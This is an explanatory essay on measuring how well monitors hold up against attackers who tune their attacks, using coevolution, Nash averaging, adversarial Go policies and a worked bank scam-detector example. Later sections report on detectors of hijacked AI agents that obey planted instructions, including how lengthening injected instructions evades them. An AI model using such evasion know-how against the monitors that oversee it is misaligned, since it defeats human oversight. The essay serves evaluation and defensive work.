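Operator X's monitor improved, with version 3 much better than version 1 on every set of attacks, but its catch rate stayed at 60% because the attackers improved just as fast. Operator Y's catch rate rose from 60% to 80%, but its version 3 catches only half as many of the first-round attacks as version 1 did. Averaged over the three rounds of attacks, Operator Y's version 3 catches 50%, compared with 55% for version 1.

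Cliff and Miller introduced tables of this kind in 1995. They matched the best individual of each generation against the best opponents of earlier generations, which fills in the table below the bold diagonal. Nolfi and Floreano later filled in the rest by adding opponents from future generations, as Miconi and Channon explain in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*. An operator who keeps every version of the monitor and every attack set can build the full table. The number of cells grows with the square of the number of rounds, but a sample is often enough. In runs of 500 generations, Miconi and Channon tested only every tenth generation, which cut the number of matches by a factor of 100.

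### Local, historical and global progress

Miconi (2009), in *Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"*, argues that researchers had been using "progress" for three different things:

- **Local progress** is better performance than earlier versions against current opponents.
- **Historical progress** is better performance against the opponents met so far.
- **Global progress** is better performance against all possible opponents.

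Operator Y made local progress, since version 3 catches 80% of the newest attacks and version 1 would catch 50%, but its monitor got worse against past attacks. Operator X made both local and historical progress. Neither half of the table can establish global progress, which is what an operator wants. Miconi compares the mistake of inferring global progress from results against past opponents to testing a classifier on its own training data. The cells above the diagonal are slightly better evidence, because they contain attacks that were new to the monitor. But those attacks usually descend from earlier ones, so they aren't an independent test either.

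In one run in Miconi's thesis, two populations of simulated creatures competed to get close to a cube. Around generation 110, one population had a champion that could beat all 50 sampled opponents from the other population, including those from later generations. By generation 120, the population had replaced this champion with a creature that did slightly better against the current opponent, whose descendants soon learned to beat the replacement. An operator who always keeps the version with the best score on this month's attacks could discard a better monitor in the same way.

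A perfect historical record isn't conclusive either. Miconi tested champions from two separate runs, each against 150 opponents from both runs. Two champions, from generations 340 and 360 of the first run, beat nearly all of them. The champion from generation 110 did much worse, although its record within its own run was also perfect.

Many operators guard against forgetting by adding every old attack to the training data. The equivalent in coevolution is a "hall of fame" of past opponents that new individuals must also face. Nolfi and Floreano found that this made historical progress steadier, but in some circumstances the resulting robots lost to robots trained without it. Miconi attributes this to the growing archive, which makes the challenge less and less varied because each new opponent is a smaller share of the total.

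### Testing against opponents from separate runs

*Global progress* can be estimated by using opponents that evolved separately. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) did this for simulated predator robots, which tried to touch their prey as quickly as possible, and prey robots, which tried to escape. It compared four training methods, with ten runs of each and the same amount of simulation per run:

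- **Archive** trains each generation against ten opponents drawn at random from all past champions.
- **Maxsolve\*** does the same but limits the archive to 25,000 opponents and removes weak ones.
- **Archive\*** has ten populations that evolve separately and contribute to one archive.
- **Generalist** trains copies of some robots against ten opponents, tests the copies against all 80 in the opposing population, and keeps those that outperform the worst existing robots on the full set.

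The researchers then pooled the champions from all 40 runs and tested every predator against every prey. Each robot's score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Training method | Predators | Prey |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Maxsolve* | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Archive* | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Generalist | 0.57 | 0.72 |

Robots trained with each of the four methods improved in the long run, but only the Generalist robots improved without setbacks. Going from one population to ten raised the predators' score by half, which suggests that an operator would gain more from several independent groups of attackers than from a longer archive of one group's work. The Generalist result suggests checking each repair on attacks that weren't used to make it. These results come from one task, though, and the study didn't test anything like a monitor.

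Predators with high average scores could also have individual weaknesses. One generally effective Generalist predator started spinning harmlessly on the spot whenever a particular prey moved back and forth in front of it. With 40 opponents in the test, a weakness like that lowers a predator's score by at most a fortieth, but an attacker who knew about it would use it every time.

### When no ranking exists

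So far, "better" has meant a higher average. Sometimes an average hides the fact that each monitor is good against some attacks and bad against others, in a circle. Here is an invented case with three monitors and three attack methods:

| Monitor | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| B | 10% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| C | 50% | 10% | 90% | 50% |

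B has a higher catch rate than A on two of the three attacks, C beats B on two, and A beats C on two, so no ranking is consistent with all three comparisons.

Suppose an operator is using monitor A and the attackers discover attack 3. The catch rate drops to 10%, so the operator switches to C, which raises it to 90%. The attackers move to attack 2, which C mostly misses, and the operator switches to B. The attackers then move to attack 1, which B mostly misses, and the operator goes back to A. Each of the three switches raised the catch rate from 10% to 90%, but the operator has ended up with the original monitor.

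Circles like this also occur in practice. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from Go, involving two versions of AlphaGo and an older program called Zen. One version was built on AlphaGo's value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other on its policy network, which suggests moves. The value version beat the policy version in 70% of games, the policy version beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the value version in 60% of games. Elo ratings, which give each player a single number, predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings.

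### Adding copies of an attack

Averages also depend on how many versions of each attack the evaluator includes. If someone adds a copy of attack 3 to the invented set, C's average rises to 60%, B's stays at 50% and A's falls to 40%. Copying attack 1 instead would put A first with 60% and B last with 40%. This can happen without any cheating, because a search against one monitor often returns dozens of variations on the same trick.

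Adding a near-copy of a task can also change how programs rank. Balduzzi and colleagues describe three programs with average scores of 86, 85 and 84 on three tasks. Adding a slight variation on the third task changes the averages to 84, 85 and 88, so the best and worst programs swap places.

Their remedy, Nash averaging, lets a game decide how much each attack counts. One player chooses a mixture of monitors, p, to make the catch rate as high as possible. The other chooses a mixture of attacks, q, to make it as low as possible. If S is the table of catch rates, the solution is the pair of mixtures that solves

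max over p, min over q, of pᵀSq

Each monitor's score is then its average catch rate, with attacks weighted by q. If several solutions exist, the method uses the one that spreads the weights most evenly.

In the example with three attacks, each attack gets a weight of one third and every monitor scores 50%. If someone adds a copy of attack 3, the original and the copy get one sixth each, and the scores stay at 50%. A near-copy that every monitor catches one percentage point more often gets no weight, because the attacking player always prefers the original.

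The method can also be tried on the voice detectors. Panariello and colleagues tuned a set of filters with 513 coefficients on each of three detectors. On a plain average over the three sets, SSL has the lowest equal error rate at 2.7%, followed by AASIST at 5.0% and RawNet2 at 14.8%. When the error rates are treated as payoffs in the game, the filters tuned on SSL get 66% of the weight, those tuned on AASIST get 34% and those tuned on RawNet2 get none. AASIST and SSL then tie at 4.7%, and RawNet2 has 11.2%. Adding another set of filters tuned on a close relative of AASIST would probably have raised AASIST's plain average. Its Nash average would hardly have changed, provided that the new filters affected all the detectors in the same way as those tuned on AASIST.

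Every monitor that gets some weight in the solution has the same score, because otherwise the first player would drop the weaker one. So the tie between AASIST and SSL means that each covers something the other doesn't, not that they are equally good. The same applies to Balduzzi and colleagues' best-known result, which compared 20 players, mostly programs, on 54 Atari games. Several programs had passed the human player on ordinary averages, but the human tied for first under Nash averaging. They concluded that the collection has too many games that suit programs and too few that test specifically human skills.

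### What Nash averaging gets wrong

Suppose the evaluator accidentally includes a harmless item as a fourth attack, and no monitor flags it. The plain averages all fall from 50% to 37.5%, which is too low, but by the same amount for every monitor. Under Nash averaging, the attacking player puts all the weight on the new item and every monitor scores zero, however it does on the others, so one bad label can make the whole comparison useless. Balduzzi and colleagues describe the method as harsh and acknowledge that it is only as good as its data.

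*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) raises two more objections. Nash averaging may judge the players on just a few tasks even when plenty of data exist, and because it ignores copies, it can't give more weight to tasks that matter more. In monitor evaluations, the number of copies sometimes reflects how common an attack is. If 80% of the attacks an operator faces are of type 3 and the rest divide equally between the other two types, then C really does catch 78% of them and A only 22%. A bank with good records of past fraud should weight attacks by how often they occur. Nash averaging suits cases where attackers can freely switch to whatever works.

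A tiny change in the scores can also shift the weights sharply. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the old weights remain nearly optimal when that happens, but two evaluators with slightly different measurements could still publish quite different lists of which attacks matter. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) also notes that a later version of the method, extended to games with more players, doesn't guarantee the protection against copies.

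### A sufficient set of attacks

If copies add nothing, how many attacks does a fair comparison need? De Jong and Pollack answered a version of this question in "Ideal Evaluation from Coevolution" (2004). As de Jong explains in *The challenge of accurate evaluation*, they showed that for any given group of candidates, a limited set of tests can give exactly the same evaluation as all possible tests.

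"Evaluation" here treats each attack as a separate goal, which is stricter than averaging. Monitor A counts as better than monitor B only if A catches every attack B catches and at least one more. To compare the two, an evaluator needs to know whether there is any attack that only A catches and any that only B catches. One example of each is enough, and further attacks don't change the comparison. Comparing n monitors therefore takes at most n(n − 1) attacks, one for each ordered pair, which is 6 for three monitors and 90 for ten.

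Attacks that distinguish one monitor from another are hard to find. If monitor A really is better than monitor B, no attack exists that B catches and A misses, but a failed search for one can't prove that, as the broken image-classifier defences showed. A set of attacks that is sufficient to compare some monitors is sufficient only for those monitors, so after each repair the evaluator has to look for attacks that distinguish the new version from all the others.

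De Jong's *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive* offered a practical substitute, an archive of candidates and tests that grows whenever a search finds an improvement. According to Miconi's thesis, a new test enters only if a newly admitted candidate passes it and no earlier candidate did. For monitors, this would mean storing an attack when a repaired version catches it and every earlier version missed it. Such an archive records all the progress detected so far, but it can't include distinctions that nobody has found.

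Even a perfect set might not show which monitor is best. When monitors have different strengths, each usually catches something another misses, so neither counts as better. Miconi cites experiments by Ficici and Pollack in which, by this standard, no candidate beat more than 75% of those explored. The set also can't be used to measure a catch rate, because it contains one example of each difference, however rare or common.

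### Go programs that learned the old attack

Go provides a test of whether repeated repair works. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers to play against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attackers won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into serious blunders, not by playing well. The same attack worked unchanged on other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

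KataGo versions trained to resist the attack still had the underlying weakness. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) then tested three defences that were more thorough. In the first, KataGo practised against itself from positions that arise in the attack. In the second, an attacker searched for new ways to win and KataGo learned to stop them, over several rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer to test whether the convolutional design caused the weakness.

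The repeated rounds and the practice positions both produced hardened programs that could cope with the original attack, but attackers newly trained against these programs could still beat them. The new design didn't solve the problem either.

An evaluator who tested the repaired programs only on the original attack would have reported a success. In the earlier notation, with M₁ as the original program and M₂ as the repaired one, that test measures C(M₂, A(M₁, k)), the score on transferred attacks. This score makes M₂ look especially robust because M₂ has also trained on those attacks or similar ones. A new search against M₂, which measures C(M₂, A(M₂, k)), exposed the weakness.

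Robustness should be fairly easy to achieve in Go. The programs normally play far better than any human, and according to the 2024 paper, Go has no fundamental trade-off between playing well normally and playing well under attack. A monitor's operator has to balance catching attacks against avoiding false alarms. On the other hand, a Go attacker can play the same program repeatedly, while a monitor's operator can sometimes prevent repeated attempts.

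### Detector builders and detector breakers

The Voight-Kampff tasks run detection and attack as separate competitions. Teams at PAN, a series of text analysis contests, build detectors of AI-written text, and teams at ELOQUENT, a related lab, supply texts meant to fool them. The first edition had 30 detector submissions but only 4 from the attacking teams, according to Webis' *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Authorship Verification* (2024). A detector that did well had therefore faced few attackers, even if they supplied many texts.

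The task has also changed from year to year. In 2024, a detector received one human text and one AI text and had to identify which was which. It only had to give the AI text the higher score, so it didn't need a threshold. In 2025, it had to classify each text separately, and the text might have been altered to hide its origin, according to PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2025* (2025). The measures that year included false positive and false negative rates, which depend on a threshold. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) describes the main aim of the 2025 edition as testing detectors on unknown alterations. A lower score in 2025 than in 2024 could come from the harder task, the altered texts or a worse detector.

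PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026) offers entrants the same three baseline detectors for this task as the year before, which makes it easier to compare results between years. The detectors are based on word frequencies, text compression and a published method called Binoculars. If the organisers run an unchanged baseline on both years' texts, any change in its score must come from the texts. If a new entry gains ten points and the baselines also gain ten, the test was probably just easier. But comparing against baselines can't account for everything, because texts tuned to fool one kind of detector may not affect another.

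### Attacks held back from every round

An operator can also set some attacks aside at the start, never train on them, and test every version of the monitor against them. If operator Y had held back a third of the first-round attacks, the fall from 60% to about 30% would have been obvious, even while the current catch rate was rising. A higher catch rate on the held-back attacks would be evidence that the repairs generalized beyond the training examples.

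How much more general depends on how the operator chose the held-back attacks. If one search produced 300 variations on five tricks and the operator held back 100 at random, the monitor would train on close variants of nearly every attack in the test. Holding back every variation on one trick is a harder test. Holding back all the attacks from a separate team that started from scratch and never saw the others is harder still, and these attacks are the closest equivalent to Miconi's opponents from another run.

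The held-back attacks also become a less reliable test if their results guide decisions, because of the winner's curse. If ten versions of a monitor each have a true catch rate of 80% and the operator keeps whichever does best on 200 held-back attacks, its measured catch rate would be about 84% on average, assuming independent errors. The versions face the same attacks and probably make similar mistakes, so the real overstatement would be smaller, but it could build up over many rounds. The test becomes unreliable sooner if the operator reads the individual misses and writes training examples to fix them, even without training on the attacks themselves.

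A larger test set doesn't make up for kinds of attack that are missing from it. If a monitor catches all of 300 held-back attacks, drawn at random from some population, we can be 95% confident that it misses less than 1% of that population. Catching all of 10,000 would give a much tighter limit, but only for the same population. Attacks collected before a repair can't include any that somebody tuned against the repaired version, and in Go those were the ones that mattered. Measuring the catch rate against them requires a new search after the last repair. If the operator then trains the monitor on what the search finds, the result describes the earlier version, which is no longer in use.

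## How to report the score

A catch rate means little until the reader knows how somebody found the attacks. In this invented example, a bank is choosing between three monitors that flag scam messages, called Alder, Birch and Cedar, and an evaluator sends this report:

> We tested the monitors on 200 optimised scam messages. Cedar caught 84%, Birch 46% and Alder 31%, with standard errors below 4 points. Cedar is the most robust.

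The three catch rates are correct, but the bank can't use them to choose a monitor. The evaluator tuned all 200 messages on Alder, and monitors did worse the more they resembled it. Birch has the same base model as Alder, while Cedar has a different one. Nobody tested Cedar against messages tuned on Cedar. The messages are also variations on only ten scams, so the standard errors are far too small.

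### What to record about the attacks

The evaluator should name every monitor the attacks were tuned against and every monitor evaluated, and give each one's version, base model, training data and source of labels. Company names aren't enough, because different companies may use the same base model. If a vendor won't reveal its base model, the evaluator should write "unknown", because readers may take a blank to mean that the monitors are unrelated.

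The bank also needs to know what feedback the attack search received. Scammers who learn only whether a message got through get much less information than an evaluator who sees a suspicion score or a gradient. The draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which gives evaluators common terms for describing this feedback.

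A report should give the stopping rule along with the search budget, because attacks transfer less well when the search stops at its first success. Two evaluators with the same limit of 500 attempts can therefore produce quite different attack sets if their stopping rules differ. People also adjust a search by hand between runs. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) advises evaluators who refine a test over several runs to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. That advice concerns tests of what language models can do, but a similar log would show how much human effort went into attacking each monitor.

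The more candidates were discarded, the stronger the selection was. To avoid the winner's curse, the evaluator should rescore the chosen version with the target and report the second score.

Removing failed attacks can distort a comparison badly. Alder caught 62 of the 200 messages, and an evaluator might delete those as failures and score everyone on the other 138. Suppose Birch caught 50 of the deleted messages and Cedar caught 56. On the remaining 138, Birch catches 30% and Cedar 81%, so Cedar's lead grows from 38 points to 51. Li gives a formula for benchmarks that leave out whole items, and it fits this case. If the evaluator removes a share W of the attacks, the difference between two monitors on the full set is

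D = (1 − W) × D_kept + W × D_removed

Here W is 0.31, D_kept is 50.7 points and D_removed is 9.7 points, so D is 38 points. Without D_removed, a reader could still use W and D_kept to work out that D is between 4 and 66 points, which puts Cedar ahead either way. They couldn't work out that range without knowing how many attacks the evaluator had deleted. The evaluator should still remove attacks that raters reject because the rewording made them harmless, but should count them separately.

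The threshold is only useful when reported with the false alarm rate, the harmless cases used to measure that rate, and whether the evaluator fixed the threshold before the test. The final item to report is how much the errors of each target, meaning a monitor the attacks were tuned against, overlap with those of each evaluated monitor. One measure of overlap is error consistency (kappa) on untuned attacks. Another is the effect of attacks transferred from the target, as a share of the effect of attacks tuned directly against the evaluated monitor. The second measure is more relevant to tuned attacks, but it requires searching for attacks against both monitors.

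### Attacks that come in families

The 200 messages come from ten families of 20, where a family is a set of attacks that use the same trick. A monitor that recognises a fake refund in one wording will often recognise it in another, so 20 versions of one scam tell us less than 20 unrelated scams. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of attacks per family and ρ is the correlation between a monitor's results on two attacks from the same family. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 10.5. The 200 attacks then carry about as much information as 200/10.5, or 19, independent ones. For a catch rate of 60%, the standard error rises from 3.5 percentage points to 11.2. The table shows other ways to build the attack set, with the same ρ and the same catch rate.

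| Families | Attacks per family | Total attacks | Effective sample | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 | 3.5 points |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 67 | 6.0 points |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 19 | 11.2 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 20 | 11.0 points |

Spreading 200 attacks over 40 tricks instead of ten nearly halves the standard error, but generating 50 times as many versions of the same ten tricks hardly reduces it. The standard error also depends on ρ. If ρ were 0.1, ten tricks with 20 versions each would give a standard error of 5.9 points.

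The right standard error also depends on what the evaluator wants to generalise to. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider population is more uncertain, and NIST notes that two language models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population.

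The monitor caught 120 of these 200 attacks. If it always gives the same answer to the same message, that 60% catch rate has no sampling error for these exact attacks. The standard error is about 2.4 points for new versions of the same ten tricks, and 11.2 points for new tricks drawn from the same source. The usual formula gives 3.5 points, which is wrong in all three cases.

An evaluator can get the standard error of 11.2 points without estimating ρ, by calculating a catch rate for each family and treating the ten rates as the data. In this example, their standard deviation would be about 35 points, and dividing by the square root of 10 gives about 11. With only ten families, a 95% interval should extend 2.26 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 35% to 85%.

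With more families, evaluators can resample whole families at random and see how much the result changes. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) does this with 2,686 recorded runs of AI agents, resampled as 117 groups of runs that shared a task. The paper also reports repeating about 500 calls to each of two language-model monitors and getting the same verdict 97% of the time. These monitors were consistent, but evaluators have to repeat some calls to find out whether their own monitor is too.

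### The same evaluation, reported properly

The evaluator completes the bank's evaluation by running two more searches from the same 200 scam messages, one against Birch and one against Cedar. The report can then begin with the test conditions.

| Item | Entry in the report |
|---|---|
| Lineage | Alder and Birch are separate fine-tunes of one base model. Cedar has a different base model, training data and source of labels. |
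| Starting cases | 200 real scams from last year's records, 20 of each of ten kinds |
| Feedback to the search | The target's suspicion score for every attempt, without gradients |
| Budget and stopping rule | 500 attempts per message, always used in full. Doubling the budget on 50 messages got one more past Cedar and none past the others. |
| Discarded candidates | 499 of every 500 versions. The target scored the chosen version a second time. |
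| Failed attacks | Kept. Raters who didn't know the target rejected 23 versions as harmless, and the evaluator replaced each with the lowest-scoring version they accepted. |
| Threshold | Fixed in advance for each monitor to give 1% false alarms on ordinary customer messages. A second sample of 10,000 messages gave 0.9% to 1.0%. |
| Error overlap (kappa on the original scams) | Alder and Birch 0.63, Alder and Cedar 0.06, Birch and Cedar 0.08 |

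The cross-scoring table comes next. It gives catch rates, with those for direct attacks in bold, and marks whether each transferred attack was tuned against a related or an unrelated monitor.

| Attacks tuned on | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 92% | 90% | 88% |
| Alder | **31%** (target) | 46% (related) | 84% (unrelated) |
| Birch | 49% (related) | **35%** (target) | 81% (unrelated) |
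| Cedar | 85% (unrelated) | 83% (unrelated) | **24%** (target) |
| Worst entry | 31% | 35% | 24% |
| Share of messages with every version caught | 28% | 30% | 23% |

The evaluator should also state which of the three quantities each number estimates. The top row estimates C(M, P), the catch rate on a named population (here, last year's recorded scams with the ten kinds weighted equally). The bold figures estimate C(M, A(M, 500)), the catch rate against direct attacks with 500 attempts each. The other figures in those three rows estimate C(M, A(T, 500)), the catch rate against transferred attacks. In the last row, a message counts as caught only if the monitor flags the original and all three tuned versions, which gives the tightest upper limit on the worst case.

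This report also includes Cedar's 84%, but shows that it comes from attacks tuned against an unrelated monitor. Cedar has the lowest catch rate of the three against attacks tuned against itself. The bank shouldn't conclude from this that Cedar is the weakest, because with ten families and a ρ of 0.5, each bold figure has a standard error of about 10 points, which is too large to rank the monitors on direct attacks.

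Attacks tuned on Alder lowered Birch's catch rate by 44 points, from 90% to 46%. That is 80% of the 55-point drop from attacks tuned on Birch itself. The same attacks lowered Cedar's catch rate by only 4 points, compared with 64 for attacks tuned on Cedar. If scammers can get a copy of Alder, keeping Birch secret gives the bank little protection.

A one-sentence report on Cedar could read: "At a 1% false alarm rate, Cedar caught 88% of last year's scams, 81% to 84% of attacks tuned on two unrelated monitors, and 24% of attacks tuned on Cedar with 500 attempts each." An evaluator who can't run the search against Cedar should write "not tested" in place of the 24%.

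### Precision when attacks are rare

The bank's staff will want to know how many of the alerts are real scams. This share is called precision, and it depends on how common scams are:

precision = πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of cases that are attacks, c is the catch rate and f is the false alarm rate. Suppose one message in 1,000 is a scam and Cedar has a false alarm rate of 1%. In a million messages, Cedar would flag 9,990 harmless ones. If the scams resembled last year's, it would also flag 880 of the 1,000 scams, and its precision would be 8%. If every scammer had practised on Cedar, it would flag only 240 scams, and its precision would fall to 2.3%.

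Published tests often contain a far higher share of attacks than an operator would see. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of detectors that look for hijacked or misbehaving AI agents. In the test sets that also included normal cases, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the total, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

They then ran their own test of three detectors on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic records of agents' tool calls. In some of the records, an agent obeys instructions an attacker had planted. Two of the detectors were trained on AgentDrift. The third, AlignmentCheck, is a prompt released by Meta that has a language model judge whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. They calculated precision for a service where 2% of sessions are attacks.

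| Detector | AUROC | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool counts and simple behaviour | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Sequence of tool calls | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| AlignmentCheck on Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck on Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

The detector in the top row has a respectable AUROC, but it would raise about 12 false alarms for every real attack it found. The sequence detector is better, but it caught 68% of attacks at a threshold meant to catch 80%.

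Precision depends just as much on which harmless cases the evaluator includes. AgentDrift has ordinary harmless records and a smaller group of hard ones, which the detector in the top row flags more than three times as often. Its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless records were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard. Abbasi and colleagues therefore recommend stating the mix of harmless cases beside every precision figure and giving precision at several attack rates, such as 1% to 10%.

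These attackers made no attempt to evade the detectors. The trained detectors relied heavily on the length of the text that tools returned to the agent, which an attacker partly controls. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to each planted instruction, the top-row detector's catch rate fell from 77.1% to 3.3%. If its false alarm rate stayed the same, its precision would be about 0.35%, so a flagged session would be less likely to be an attack than a session picked at random. The researchers didn't check whether agents would still obey the longer instructions. Only one of the eleven evaluations they examined tested attackers who adapt to the detector.

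### Overlap on the defender's side

Tuning attacks against a similar monitor makes the monitor being evaluated look worse. A monitor can also look better than it is if its developer trained it on the benchmark used to score it or wrote its prompt with that benchmark in mind.

Abbasi and colleagues included a simple detector that only counts words and pairs of words. After training on AgentDrift, it had an AUROC of 0.999 on new AgentDrift cases but 0.520, hardly better than guessing, on recorded runs from another benchmark, AgentDojo. The other detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better on AgentDojo.

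The word counter had learned how the benchmark's builders generated their data. The token "2026", for example, appeared in 74% of the harmless training records, 5% of the records of hijacked agents and none of the hard harmless records. AgentDojo has the same weakness. Five fixed phrases appear in 99.6% of its successful attacks and in none of its harmless runs, and a word counter trained on AgentDojo had an AUROC of 0.996 there. That result also shows that AgentDojo is not too hard for such a detector. Abbasi and colleagues recommend this kind of control whenever someone reports that a detector failed on a new benchmark.

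AlignmentCheck needed no training on either benchmark, and its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930 with Llama and 0.934 with Claude. But Meta had already evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, so the researchers warn that these figures may be too high. If a developer tries several prompts on a benchmark and keeps the best, that selection alone will inflate the score, even though no model has trained on the data.

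The choice of model to write the test cases can also raise a monitor's score. A Llama 3.3 model generated the AgentDrift benchmark, where AlignmentCheck had a higher AUROC with Llama than with Claude (0.856 against 0.817). On AgentDojo, the two were practically tied. Llama may have done better on AgentDrift because a Llama model wrote the text, although the two models also differ in ability.

An evaluator should ask each developer whether they used the benchmark to train the monitor, choose its prompt or set its threshold, and which model wrote the test cases. A score on a second benchmark is a useful check, but it also depends on which cases that benchmark includes. When Abbasi and colleagues added 4,987 failed hijacking attempts to AgentDojo's harmless cases, the AUROC of an unchanged detector based on tool counts rose from 0.47 to 0.63.

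### What existing standards ask for

People who make fake fingerprints and masks pose much the same problem as attackers who tune text, and biometric testing has an international standard for reporting the results. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) defines the miss rate separately for each "species" of attack, meaning all the fakes made by one method. It also defines a summary figure, the miss rate for the most successful species within a given attack potential. Attack potential covers the attacker's knowledge, proficiency, resources and motivation.

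An example in the standard shows why an average isn't enough. One system detects 90% of attacks overall, catching every attack from nine species and none from the tenth. Another detects 85% of the attacks from each species. From a security standpoint the first system is worse, because an attacker who learned about the tenth species could get through every time. If the operator could stop attackers from using that species, the first system would be better.

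Evaluators of text monitors could follow this rule by reporting the catch rate for each attack family and the lowest of those rates. The lowest measured rate tends to be too low when families are small. If a monitor's true catch rate is 60% on all ten families and each has 20 attacks, the lowest measured rate will be about 43% on average. Evaluators could correct this by testing the monitor on new attacks from the family with the lowest measured rate and reporting the catch rate on those.

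ISO/IEC warns that testers can't assume an error rate for one set of fakes applies to another, and that a different laboratory may not get the same result. Any miss rate above zero proves only that the attack can succeed, and a more skilled tester might succeed more often with the same materials. Monitor evaluators could usefully print a similar warning beside a catch rate on tuned attacks.

Li has four recommendations for benchmark builders and people who compare models:

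- State the population that the benchmark covers, and name the population and the measure behind any claim about rankings.
- Describe the selection well enough for others to repeat it, including the panel's members, their lines and how the rule handles ties.
- Report whether a compared model or a relative sat on the panel, keep those models apart from the rest, and say whether the answers used for selection are also the ones being scored.
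- Keep the individual results and code, and report changes in score, changes in order and statistically established reversals separately.

Li found in an audit that benchmark builders often leave this information out. Of ten widely used benchmarks in fields such as link prediction and product recommendation, seven excluded between 20% and 99.97% of the cases they could have evaluated. Five had restrictions that their documentation didn't fully describe. One of them tests a scientific paper only if it has at least six references within the benchmark's collection.

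The recommendations on panels apply directly to attack sets that somebody filtered with monitors. They don't cover a search budget, a stopping rule or feedback, because Li studied selection from a fixed pool. The biometric standard's attack potential covers part of what they omit, so a good report on tuned attacks needs both the panel recommendations and the attack potential.

Guidance for AI evaluators covers less of the problem so far. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide to defining, running and reporting automated tests of language models and agents. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft recommends that evaluators qualify their claims and consider publishing results for individual items as well as totals, and it lists releasing transcripts as an emerging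 practice. The Princeton researchers wanted NIST to also recommend repeating runs and reporting worst-case results and the severity of failures. All three would be useful for an attack set, since missing one message that empties an account is worse than missing ten that waste a minute.

The UK is a member of the International Network, whose July 2026 guide also covers automated tests. The guide excludes adversarial testing and the interpretation of results, the two subjects that matter most here, but one of its rules fits monitors well. Evaluators should always grade outputs by the same criteria, but they may prompt each model differently to find out what it can do. For monitors, this would mean using the same definition of harm and the same false alarm rate throughout, but searching separately for attacks on each monitor.

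The UK AI Security Institute also contributed a co-author to the NIST taxonomy by Hamin, which is open for comments until December 18, 2026. A reporting standard could use the taxonomy's definitions, but an evaluator still has to decide what to report.

### What to publish and what to hold back

A full report could help attackers. Scammers would learn from the bank's cross-scoring table that practising on Alder is a good way to get past Birch, and a table of results by family would show them which scam to try. The biometric standard's example depends on this danger, because the system that misses one species is safe only while attackers don't know which one.

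If the attacks are published, developers may also train on them, deliberately or because the text ends up in a general training set. Later scores will then overstate what the monitor can do. The International Network recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. NIST's evaluation programme also keeps its test data from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

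If an evaluator withholds everything, outsiders can't check whether the attacks were really harmful or whether the search for them was any good, so they have to trust a search that may have failed. Many published defences of image classifiers turned out to be ineffective, which researchers discovered only because they could attack the defences themselves.

Most items in the format reveal little that an attacker could use. A budget of 500 attempts, a false alarm rate of 1% or the fact that raters rejected 23 messages won't help anyone write a scam. The names of the target monitors are more sensitive, particularly when an attacker can download one of them. The bank needs to know Alder's name, but the public version of its report could call Alder "a public detector with the same base model as Birch", although an attacker might still guess which one it is.

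Results for individual attacks are useful even without the attacks' text. An evaluator can publish a table in which each row has a code for the attack, a code for its family and each monitor's verdict. Other researchers could then recalculate the standard errors by family, measure how much the monitors' errors overlap and see how the results change without the failed attacks. The evaluator can give the full attacks to a few outside reviewers, who can check the harm labels and try to improve on the search.

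The evaluator can also publish a hash of the withheld file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. Abbasi and colleagues used one to register their plan for testing AlignmentCheck before they ran the test. Publishing an attack set's hash before the test would make it possible to prove later that nobody added or removed attacks after seeing the scores.

If the operator replaces the monitor with one that has the same base model, many of the withheld attacks may still work, so the evaluator should test them on the new monitor before releasing them.
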